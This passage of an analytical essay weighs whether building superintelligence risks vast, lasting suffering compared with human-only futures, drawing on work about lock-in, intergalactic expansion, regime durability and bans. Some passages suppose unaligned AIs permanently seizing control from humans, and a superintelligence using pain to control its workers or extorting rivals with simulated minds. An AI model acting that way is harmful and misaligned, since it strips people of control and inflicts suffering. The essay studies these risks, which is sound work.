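If nobody learns to align AI, no ruler can build a perfectly loyal state. Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons why this may not prevent lock-in. First, a ruler would need only a fairly easy form of alignment, because AI of human ability would be enough and its values would not have to match the ruler's exactly. Second, an institution that already dominated the world could use slow and expensive alignment methods, because it could stop anyone else from deploying cheaper, less reliable AI. A group still competing for dominance would lack this second advantage and might have to rely on AI that it could not fully trust.

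The other reason is that failure would probably not return the world to ordinary human politics. If developers kept building more AIs, and more capable ones, without learning to align them, those AIs could take control from humans permanently. That would be a lock-in, because it would settle who makes the decisions, even if the AIs' values kept changing.

Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss how stable a society would be after such a takeover. The ruling AIs might have trouble aligning their successors, so their original goals might not last. MacAskill expects that the AIs would probably keep building a growing civilisation anyway. If alignment stays unsolved, a tyrant's chosen values are therefore less likely to endure, but that is no reason to expect that humans could regain power and stop any suffering the AIs caused.

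## How expansion into space would enlarge a bad future

Step 2 of the argument, expansion across space, matters because a regime that ruled a single planet could do only limited harm, even if it kept its values for a million years.

| | Small | Vast |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A dictator runs torture prisons in one country for ten years, until a revolt closes them | A civilisation of a million star systems builds workers that feel pain, then replaces them with painless ones a century later |
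| Lasting | A cruel world government rules Earth, and only Earth, for a million years | Workers labour in pain across millions of galaxies for as long as the stars burn |

Either property might be enough for an s-risk by itself. Ten billion people kept in misery for a million years would endure 10¹⁶ person-years of it in total. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and if they lived for 40 years on average, that total is 2,500 times the combined length of all their lives.

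The argument depends on the future being both permanent and vast, because it compares superintelligence with a human-only future. Humans without superintelligence might also produce a cruel and lasting world government, so permanence on one planet does not clearly separate the two paths. Vastness alone does not separate them either, because a vast civilisation that could still notice and end its own cruelties would be correctable, which is the advantage claimed for human-only futures. A future that is both lasting and vast would contain more suffering than one planet could hold, with little prospect of anyone ending it.

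### How probes could reach other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could use the resources of one solar system to begin settling every galaxy within reach after a few decades of preparation. Their aim was to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

The plan begins with automated machines mining Mercury and turning the material into mirrors. The mirrors orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines, which speeds up the mining. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The mirrors then power electromagnetic guns that fire small probes directly at other galaxies.

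Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other equipment from the raw materials of an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They note that a one-gram acorn is already a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980. On arrival, the replicator would build its own mirrors and launch probes at the stars around it, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

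Braking is the expensive part. A gun at home can speed a probe up, but nothing waits at the other end to slow it down, so the probe has to carry a rocket. The relativistic rocket equation relates its mass before braking, m₀, to the mass that remains afterwards, m₁:

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) / s]

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, and s is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c, about 0.084 for a fusion rocket. At 80% of light speed, artanh(0.8) is about 1.10 and the ratio is roughly 450,000. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of nearly 14 tonnes, almost all of it fuel.

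| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed with 30-gram replicators | With 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times are based on mirrors that capture a third of the Sun's energy, guns that waste half of that, and spare probes to replace those that hit dust. Sotala and Gloor cite this work when describing a future of "tens of millions of galaxies", but even the slowest probes would reach more than that. At the other extreme, Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts about 20 billion galaxies that people on Earth could still affect with a signal sent now at the speed of light.

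Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. If fission rockets used half the available energy instead of the 90% they assume, a probe launched at 50% of light speed would need to be about a hundred times heavier. Dust matters most at high speed. At 99% of light speed, they estimate that about 31 probes would have to be launched for one to reach a distant galaxy. That number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times the density would raise it to 31¹⁰, or several hundred trillion.

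They warn that it would then become difficult to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including our own, that gravity holds together. But by their formula, slower probes need far fewer launches. At 80% of light speed, fewer than two launches are enough, and ten times as much dust would raise this to at most about 1,000. Even then, the launches would use only about as much energy as the Sun puts out in four months.

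The Fermi paradox gives a reason to doubt that expansion between galaxies is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg run the same calculation backwards and find that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Nobody has seen such a probe. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or some unknown obstacle may make these journeys impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg know of no theoretical reason for such an obstacle, and it would have to stop every species that tried.

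### How many minds the settled stars could hold

The usual estimate of how many minds a star could support comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). A computer the size of a planet, using the whole output of its star, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, which gives 10²⁵ human-like minds per star. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans.

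If each of the 116 million galaxies had as many stars as the Milky Way, about 2.5 × 10¹¹, they could hold about 3 × 10²⁹ biological humans or 3 × 10⁴⁴ digital minds. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that a civilisation uses every star to support minds, which one with other aims might not do.

In populations this large, a tiny fraction can be an enormous number of beings. In the 2016 example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones, about one in ten billion is unhappy, which would be less than one person in today's world population.

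On Bostrom's figures, all 10²⁵ victims could exist around a single star, and the 10³⁵ happy beings would need only about 4% of the stars in the Milky Way. If each victim suffered for one second, their suffering would total about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, roughly 80,000 times the combined length of all human lives so far. It would therefore exceed all past human suffering even if every human had spent every moment in equal agony.

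The comparison is less one-sided if it includes animals. If 10¹⁹ insects were alive at any given time over the past 400 million years, and all of them suffered as much as the victims in the example, their suffering would total 4 × 10²⁷ years. Each victim would have to suffer for 400 years to match that. Few people think insects suffer that much, but duration matters even at this scale. If each victim suffered for a billion years, their total would be 2.5 million times that of the insects.

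### Why settlers would be hard to call back

The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Measured in today's distances, the horizon is about 16.5 billion light years away. Most of the galaxies in well-known images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

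Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a travel budget, R_max. Settlers moving outwards at a fraction v of light speed use up R/v of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance R. Each message between that galaxy and home then uses up another R. The farthest settlement that can exchange n messages with home satisfies

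R/v + nR = R_max

and the share of the civilisation's final volume within that distance is 1/(1 + vn)³.

If settlers travel at half the speed of light, only about 30% (1/1.5³) of the volume they can reach is close enough to send even one message home, and only 12.5% (1/2³) is close enough to send a report and receive a reply. Near the speed of light, the shares fall to 12.5% and about 4%. So in most of that volume, a settlement could turn to torture without its founders ever finding out. Settlements closer to it might find out, and they could try to intervene.

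An order to come back is easier to deliver than a reply, because light travels faster than any probe. If we ignore the expansion of space, an order sent 1,000 years after a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would overtake it 100,000 years after launch, long before the probe could cross the millions of light years to another group of galaxies. MacAskill suggests in an essay for Forethought that probes could build arrays of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. An order from home could therefore redirect a fleet, provided the fleet would obey it.

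Settlers who refuse to obey are harder to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg describe dissidents who flee towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that pursuers who notice late can never catch them. To prevent this, a government might have to send "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the territory.

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together as space expands, so there is no limit on the number of messages that can be sent within a group, though one from the far side of the Milky Way takes tens of thousands of years to reach Earth. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years each group will be permanently isolated from the rest. Most of the lives the universe could support would come after that date, because civilisations could go on using their resources for trillions of years or more. If a cruel order still controlled a group when it became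 isolated, no outsider could ever end it.

All these limits depend on the standard model of cosmology being correct, which Ord says is not settled science. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, settlers could reach more galaxies, but so could rescuers.

### Who would win a war between star systems

Owners could ignore messages, so rescuers might have to fight to free anyone. Their chances depend on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory is much easier than taking it. Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in wars between galaxies, so advanced civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first.

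Part of the reason, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, is that invasion ships must carry their own braking fuel, because they cannot count on any equipment at their destination to slow them down. By the rocket equation, a 1,000-tonne warship with a fusion rocket, arriving at 80% of light speed, would need to start braking with a total mass of about 450 million tonnes. Settlers avoid this problem by sending something tiny and building the rest on arrival. Invaders could try to do the same, but they would be building a factory in a system whose owners already controlled the output of its star.

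Attackers may be able to destroy places they cannot occupy, because missiles, unlike an occupying force, do not need to brake, and large, fragile structures such as rings of mirrors might be easy targets. The threat of such an attack could deter a cruel owner, but carrying it out would be a poor way to rescue the victims.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours observes that people who want a peaceful future should hope that defenders have the advantage, because violence would then not be worthwhile. But the same advantage that protected a kind civilisation from a cruel neighbour would also protect the cruel one from anyone trying to free its victims. A cruel power would also have trouble conquering others, so its size would depend mainly on what it claimed at the start. MacAskill points out that if star systems went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most power early in settlement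 could keep nearly everything indefinitely. An auction would similarly favour whoever was richest at the time.

Expansion could also shorten a civilisation's life. The 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some disasters, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, could destroy a whole galaxy, and that any of many independent settlements might start one. If 100,000 settlements each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so, the galaxy would last about 10,000 years on average. This is a serious objection to permanence if the settlements are independent. The essay says that preventing such disasters would take an extremely demanding system of government. A government that strong could presumably also enforce other rules, including cruel ones.

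### Whether a bad feature would spread with the settlers

Cruelty that begins on one planet becomes vast only if settlers take it with them. In older models of expansion, each colony sends ships to the next star, so values could change over thousands of generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three steps between the founding culture and its most distant settlement, which gives the founders' aims fewer chances to change along the way. Each settlement would still need a way to preserve those aims over the billions of years that followed. Ord regards value drift as a real risk for such a civilisation, and says it is unclear whether values would generally change for better or worse.

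How far a civilisation would expand also depends on its founders' goals. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still want distant resources for extra computing power and stronger defences. Olson replies that resources would be worthless to it beyond the distance from which a settlement can signal home. If it expands at near light speed, this limit excludes seven-eighths of the volume it could otherwise settle. Expansion would continue past that limit if each settlement wanted the next galaxy for its own reasons. But this kind of expansion can continue even as the settlers' values change, so a particular cruelty might disappear while the civilisation spread.

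### How a superintelligent civilisation could cause suffering

A superintelligence could cause suffering most directly by using pain to control its worker programs, or subprocesses. Sotala and Gloor give a reason why these workers might have little happiness to compensate. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson theorizes that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills, strength and friendships. A central planner that supplied its workers with everything they needed would have much less use for positive emotions than for negative ones.

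A well-meaning superintelligence might also send out probes run by suffering programs, rather than take years to design painless ones, if it thought that every second of delay meant losing ten trillion potential happy lives. That figure is the lower of Bostrom's estimates for our local supercluster.

Suffering could also occur inside simulations. Bostrom calls this "mindcrime". An AI studying human psychology could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. It could simulate the evolution of life on Earth many times, including everything wild animals went through, to estimate how common aliens are. It could also create minds and threaten to hurt them to extort concessions from a rival that cared about suffering.

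In other scenarios, a superintelligence pursues something close to human values, but with one serious flaw. Its makers might have taught it to care only about humans, leaving it indifferent to every other mind it created. Or it might give too much weight to values that people once held. Sotala and Gloor recall that some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. And if an AI contained a full description of human values, a single change of sign, from maximising to minimising, would make it pursue what people most fear. Sotala and Gloor therefore think that a near miss could lead to far more suffering than a goal unrelated to humans.

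Finally, humans could remain in charge and still allow vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With 8 billion people and the 4.13 billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach, there would be about one galaxy for every two people. If one person in a million used their share for cruelty, the equivalent of about 4,000 galaxies would be controlled by 8,000 such people. Each of them could fit 10²⁵ victims around a single star. Rules agreed before settlement might prevent this. Without them, defence-dominance would make it hard for neighbours to intervene.

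### Whether digital minds can suffer

Three of these four routes mostly involve minds that run on computers, and nobody knows whether such minds can suffer. If suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, a superintelligence might rarely create suffering by accident. Even if digital minds can suffer, it may be possible to motivate them without making them suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds driven by "gradients of bliss", meaning that they would feel more or less happy but never unhappy.

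If digital minds cannot suffer, the largest possible number of victims falls by a factor of 10¹⁵, from 10²⁵ per star to 10¹⁰. But if one in 30,000 of 3 × 10²⁹ biological humans suffered badly, there would still be 10²⁵ victims. Settlers might also bring farmed animals or fill new planets with wild ones. Biological populations would be harder to establish than digital ones, though. Ord thinks travel between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Olson expects a civilisation to instead send the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds at the destination.

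The scale of step 3 therefore does not depend entirely on digital suffering. The case for accidental suffering, however, largely depends on it, because people would probably notice if billions of human settlers were in agony but might not recognise suffering in a program.

### Whether expansion needs superintelligence

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will develop self-replicating machines and some form of AI, though not necessarily superintelligence, within the next few millennia. They suggest that programmed cells or modified animal brains might work instead. The 500-tonne design from 1980 needed only basic AI, although each copy would take 500 years to reproduce.

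Superintelligence would probably make expansion happen much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and lists races to grab resources in space among the problems this would cause. But starting sooner makes little difference to a civilisation's final size. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a human civilisation without superintelligence that took a million extra years to launch its first probes would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached.

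Step 2 is therefore too strong if it means that only superintelligence makes expansion possible. It is more plausible as the claim that superintelligence would make expansion happen sooner and be more likely. But then the argument needs another reason to think human-only futures would stay small, such as a lasting decision not to expand into space. That decision would have to bind everyone because, as Armstrong and Sandberg note, expansion needs only one sufficiently powerful group that wants to settle space, escape from a government or get there before a rival.

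### Whether settlers would want or allow suffering

Bostrom's 2003 article assumes that a civilisation able to settle the local supercluster could also make its inhabitants' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilisation able to prevent suffering may not do so. In 2017, for example, about 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Technology can also enable suffering, as when advances in seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible.

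They also discuss the writer West's view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Most farmers keep animals in bad conditions because it is cheap, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency would end the practice. This is good reason to expect that few settlers would pursue suffering for its own sake. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence's workforce, whose treatment would depend on whether pain was the most efficient means of control.

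Shulman offers a different argument for optimism. Some civilisations might devote part of their resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others might do the same for suffering. If pleasure and suffering take equal energy to produce, even a slight tendency towards kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, unless a ruler without compassion prevents anyone from creating the pleasure. The argument does not rule out astronomical suffering, and the ability to mass-produce suffering would make extortion threats more frightening.

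## Whether human-only futures stay correctable

Step 4 of the argument is that people in a future without superintelligence could still notice a bad state of society and undo it with a realistic amount of effort and sacrifice. Even a correctable state may last a long time before people undo it. Slavery had critics long before any large state abolished it, and each year of delay kept millions of people enslaved.

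The standard that people "could" end a bad state is also easy to meet, since they may never do it. It is fair to judge human-only futures by how likely people are to end such a state and how long they would take, just as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judge lock-in by probability.

### What has ended bad regimes

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised past governments: intervention from abroad, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion at home. Spanish conquistadors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century, and defeat in the Second World War ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Higher living standards abroad can also weaken a regime.

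The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the death of leaders did most to change communist states. In excerpts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In an exchange reproduced in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, John Alcorn sums up the explanation as a loss of nerve among Stalin's successors that culminated in Gorbachev.

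Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can last if it keeps producing leaders as ruthless as its founders. This is difficult while freer countries exist, because a state that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals, while one that lets it in exposes its future leaders to ideas that could make them doubt the regime. He therefore most fears technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

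Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks ageing matters much less. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 podcast *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he described a statistical model of how a leader's age affects the chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian rulers lasted on average only about four years longer than the usual twelve or so. New dictators are the most likely to lose power. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again. Most are ousted by members of their own circle.

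An average can hide the few very long reigns that matter most here. If one dictator in 250 gained an extra 1,000 years and the others gained nothing, the average gain would also be four years. Every ruler in Sandberg's data was mortal, so the data cannot show whether a few would otherwise have held power for centuries.

According to the podcast's introduction, Caplan gives an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Over the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview, that implies about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. Sandberg puts the average rule without ageing at 16 years. If the risk is constant, that implies about a 6% chance of losing power each year, and a ruler would have less than a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. Stalin had already killed most of his rivals, so his risk was probably well below average, but nobody knows by how much.

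A dictator's death also rarely brings down the regime. In *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When autocrats left office in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because those other ways include coups and revolts, whose leaders often want to remove the whole regime.

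Highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army, were more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed when the leader died. An expert interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) gives a similar figure and says that after 20 years in office, death becomes the main way such leaders lose power. Kendall-Taylor argues in *When Dictators Die* that the systems of today's ageing autocrats will probably survive their deaths.

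These findings are compatible with Caplan's account. The Soviet Communist Party outlived Stalin by 38 years, and the Chinese Communist Party has outlived Mao by 50, but life under both became much less deadly. Statistics on regime survival don't measure such changes in policy, which can relieve more suffering than a change of regime.

### How often a better regime follows

They also miss the opposite case, in which a regime falls and the next one is no better. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when and how 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. More than half of those that broke down gave way to another autocracy. In Iran, for example, protests brought down the Shah's monarchy in 1979, and a theocracy replaced it. Democracy has become a more common outcome since the Cold War, but it remains less likely after violence or a highly personal dictatorship.

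Military regimes in these data fell at a rate of about 13% a year, and monarchies at about 2%. If those rates were constant, half of all military regimes would fall within 5 years and half of all monarchies within 34. Even the most durable kind of autocracy has been short-lived compared with the millions of years in the lock-in scenarios.

Popular revolt has also become a greater threat to autocrats. According to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, the share of departing autocrats who lost power this way rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% afterwards. From 2010 to 2012, which included the Arab Spring, it was one in four.

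The longer record is less encouraging. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) identified more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states and territories between 1789 and 2016. Regime breakdown came in waves, with no steady trend. Regimes most often ended through coups or transformations guided by their own rulers. High incomes and economic growth made breakdown less likely, and full autocracies were more stable than regimes that mixed autocracy with democracy.

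If the link between wealth and stability holds, it counts both for and against step 4. A human-only future could become very rich even without superintelligence, and prosperity might protect a cruel government as well as a decent one. Almost all of these regimes also had independent neighbours, so the record is of little use for predicting how a world government would fare. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time.

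### Slavery and factory farming

The abolition of slavery is the best evidence that people can correct a vast and profitable cruelty. Traders shipped about 12.5 million captives from Africa towards the Americas between the 16th and 19th centuries. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981.

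To abolish slavery, the British government paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the American Civil War. Abolition also came after thousands of years of slavery, and MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that it could easily have failed to happen. The correction is still incomplete. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

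Factory farming, by contrast, has expanded. Figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization imply that people slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961, and more than 80 billion a year by the early 2020s. The human population grew from about 3 billion to 8 billion over the same period, so the number slaughtered per person each year rose from fewer than three to about ten. Most of the increase was in chickens, which typically spend their short lives in crowded sheds.

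Factory farming still seems correctable. People know about it, and rich countries could give animals better conditions or eat fewer of them without great hardship. The European Union has already banned the smallest cages for laying hens. But the number of farmed animals has grown tenfold in sixty years, and the possibility of correction has not helped most of them much.

One reason for the difference is that enslaved people could act for themselves. They rebelled, most successfully in Haiti, and those who escaped or bought their freedom published accounts of their experiences. Chickens can do neither. No foreign power is likely to invade on their behalf, and a change of leader does not alter what most people want to eat. Their prospects depend on the compassion of the people who eat them, or on cheaper substitutes.

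If a human-only future contained conscious computer programs, they might be in the same position. The historical record therefore supports step 4 better for cruelty to humans than for cruelty to other beings, who could make up most of the victims.

### Surveillance without superintelligence

The past may be a poor guide even to human-only futures, because they could contain any AI short of superintelligence. AI-run institutions might lock in such a future, but a regime might need much less. Finnveden and colleagues think the right combination of technologies other than AI could be enough.

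In a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord expects AI to make it possible to monitor in detail everything that happens in public, online and in the physical world. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detectors could help a regime avoid hiring anyone who did not truly believe in its ideology. Rulers would still die, but they could test the convictions of every possible heir. This would address the problem that Caplan thinks undid the communist states.

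Most dictators fall to people close to them, so a regime could become much more secure by closely watching a few thousand officers and officials, and might not need to watch the whole population. Ordinary medical progress might also keep a ruler alive for longer, but Sandberg's estimate suggests that this would usually make little difference unless the ruler had also dealt with the threat of a coup.

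Technology can also help the opposition, because mobile phones and encrypted messages make it easier to organise a revolt. Ord thinks the balance might stay as it is or even shift towards freedom, but he still sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control.

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* roughly estimates a less than 1% chance that a lasting totalitarian regime will arise over the next century. It also states that most plausible routes to such a regime, and possibly all of them, involve advanced AI. This supports the claim that avoiding superintelligence would reduce the risk, but less than it first appears to, because some of the technologies involved, such as automated surveillance and autonomous weapons, do not require superintelligence and would remain legal if only superintelligence were banned.

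### How small yearly risks add up

A low risk in any one century can become a high one over the lifetime of a species. If the chance of entering a lasting bad state is *p* each year, the chance of having entered one after *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is about 5% after 50 years and 63% after 1,000. A person who wants to delay superintelligence for half a century can therefore accept a yearly risk that would be too high for someone who wants to forgo it permanently.

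The 0.1% is an illustration. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005% a year, one-twentieth of the illustrative rate. At that rate, the chance over 10,000 years would still be about 40%. Caplan's estimate covers every route to such a government, including any that involve superintelligence, so the figure for human-only futures should be lower.

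These totals assume that the yearly risk never changes. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of ever entering a lasting bad state would be only about 18%, however long humanity survived. If the risk instead fell more slowly, to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on, the chance would be about 21% after 1,000 years and 60% after a million, and it would keep rising towards 100%. The yearly risk could also rise, for instance if surveillance improved faster than the means of evading it.

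For a human-only future to stay safe for a million years, something would have to lower the risk of bad stable states and keep it low. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if such states ever became permanently unlikely, society would already have stabilised itself to some extent. That future would therefore have at least one locked-in feature, its resistance to tyranny.

The formula also assumes that nobody ever escapes the bad state. If people have some chance each year of ending it, society moves in and out, and the relevant figure is the share of time it spends there. With a yearly chance *a* of entering and *r* of leaving, the long-run share is *a*/(*a* + *r*). The table uses *a* = 0.1%.

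| Yearly chance of recovery | Average length of a bad period | Chance of being in one after 1,000 years | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% | 9% |

With a recovery rate of 1% a year, humanity would be free of such regimes about 91% of the time. Even monarchies have fallen at a higher rate than that since 1946, but many gave way to other autocracies, so real recovery is rarer than collapse. For the first thousand years, a recovery rate of 0.01% a year would be hardly better than no recovery at all.

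Ord distinguishes a dystopia that destroys humanity's potential from a "dark age", after which humanity's prospects are as good as before. The distinction would matter less to someone concerned mainly with suffering, because people who live and die in a dark age gain nothing from the recovery. The end of a dark age does, however, limit the number of victims.

### How long a ban could last

All of this assumes the future stays human-only, which requires a ban on superintelligence to hold. If the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. A 90% chance of lasting a millennium would require a yearly failure rate of about 0.01%.

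Few human rules are nearly that durable. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, a failure rate of about 3.6% a year. That is more than 300 times too high for the thousand-year ban. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), describes ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and reports that wars and other crises also destabilise them. If breaking a ban promised great power, ambitious leaders would have an unusually strong motive to break it.

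Constitutions that last tend to be ones people can change. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton found only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100, though many of the others were enacted too recently to have done so. Norway's had reached 200, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute to how easy it is to amend. Easy amendment would do little to help a permanent ban last, because it would also make the ban easier to repeal.

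Bans on particular technologies have a mixed record. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments within a couple of years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month pause in its nuclear policy that became a complete phase-out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since then. The treaty may still have prevented many other countries from doing the same. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might end the human-only future.

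Isolation can help a society give up a technology. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a time, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country that renounced superintelligence on its own would be similarly exposed, so a ban would have to cover every country capable of building it.

That group would probably grow. If the price of computation halved every three years, roughly as it has since 1945, a project that needed $1 billion of computing today would need $1 million of it in about 30 years. More efficient algorithms would lower the cost further. The ban might therefore become more likely to fail over time. If its chance of failure started at 1% a year and doubled every 20 years, the ban would have less than a 0.2% chance of lasting a century. Enforcers could slow this trend by also restricting chips and research, but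 that would require controlling far more of the economy and of science.

### Whether the ban would itself be a lock-in

Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence is an important and currently uncertain feature of the long-term future. A permanent ban that was almost sure to last would settle it, and would therefore be a lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition. This is not in itself an objection to a ban, but it is awkward for supporters of forgoing superintelligence. They praise human-only futures because later generations could reverse earlier mistakes, yet they need those generations to be unable or unwilling to reverse the ban.

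A ban on superintelligence would have a more comfortable basis if people were unwilling to build one. Most countries that abolished slavery have never come close to legalising it again, because each new generation has agreed with the decision. A ban on superintelligence might last too if people kept finding the reasons for it convincing. But laws against slavery can still serve their purpose when many people break them, as the figures on forced labour show, while broad agreement on a ban would not stop the last determined group from building a superintelligence.

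Enforcement strong enough to stop that group raises Caplan's other worry, that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government. He warns that "unification itself is the greater threat". A world authority that could inspect every laboratory and data centre would have no foreign rivals, and rivalry is one of the main forces that have weakened bad regimes. The authority could begin with a narrow purpose and later come under the control of someone with broader aims.

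In his 2008 post, Caplan dismisses most catastrophic risks, including AI. Someone who takes those risks more seriously will accept a greater danger of tyranny to avoid them. 80,000 Hours agrees that strong international institutions are vulnerable to capture, but thinks the world may need them to manage dangerous technology, and is unsure how to balance that need against the risk of capture.

A less powerful arrangement is possible. International inspectors already monitor nuclear material in many countries without governing them, and an AI treaty could limit inspections to the largest data centres and chip factories. Independent states would remain and continue to put pressure on one another. This arrangement would threaten correctability less, but it would be easier to evade, especially once a violator needed only modest equipment. Over a long ban, choosing between these two dangers would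 become harder as costs fell.

### Whether staying small would be enough

Supporters of the argument could give up the claim that human-only futures are correctable and rely on their size instead. In the worst case, a tyranny that nobody could remove would keep 10 billion people on Earth in misery for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ person-years. If 3 × 10²⁹ biological humans filled the galaxies within reach of the slowest probes, and one in a million of them suffered as badly for a single year, the total would be 3 × 10²³ person-years, or 30 million times as much.

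By this measure, a one-in-30-million chance of the second future is as bad as certainty of the first. If it is reasonable to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers like this, correctability hardly affects the comparison. People who care about total suffering could therefore base the argument on size alone. That argument would not satisfy people who object to any permanent tyranny, and a million years of misery on Earth would still be an s-risk.

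A human-only future has to stay small to remain correctable, and humans might settle other galaxies without superintelligence. Preventing this would take a permanent ban on large-scale expansion into space as well as the ban on superintelligence. If each ban had an independent 1% chance of failing every year, the chance of both surviving a century would be about 13%. One authority could enforce both bans and make their failures less independent, but it would need even more power.

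A delay of 50 years would require much less. Even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could not reach another large galaxy in that time, so the future would stay small during the delay whatever anyone decided about space. The ban would have to last for decades instead of millennia, and people could design it from the start to let a later generation end it.

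## How much weight the worst outcomes deserve

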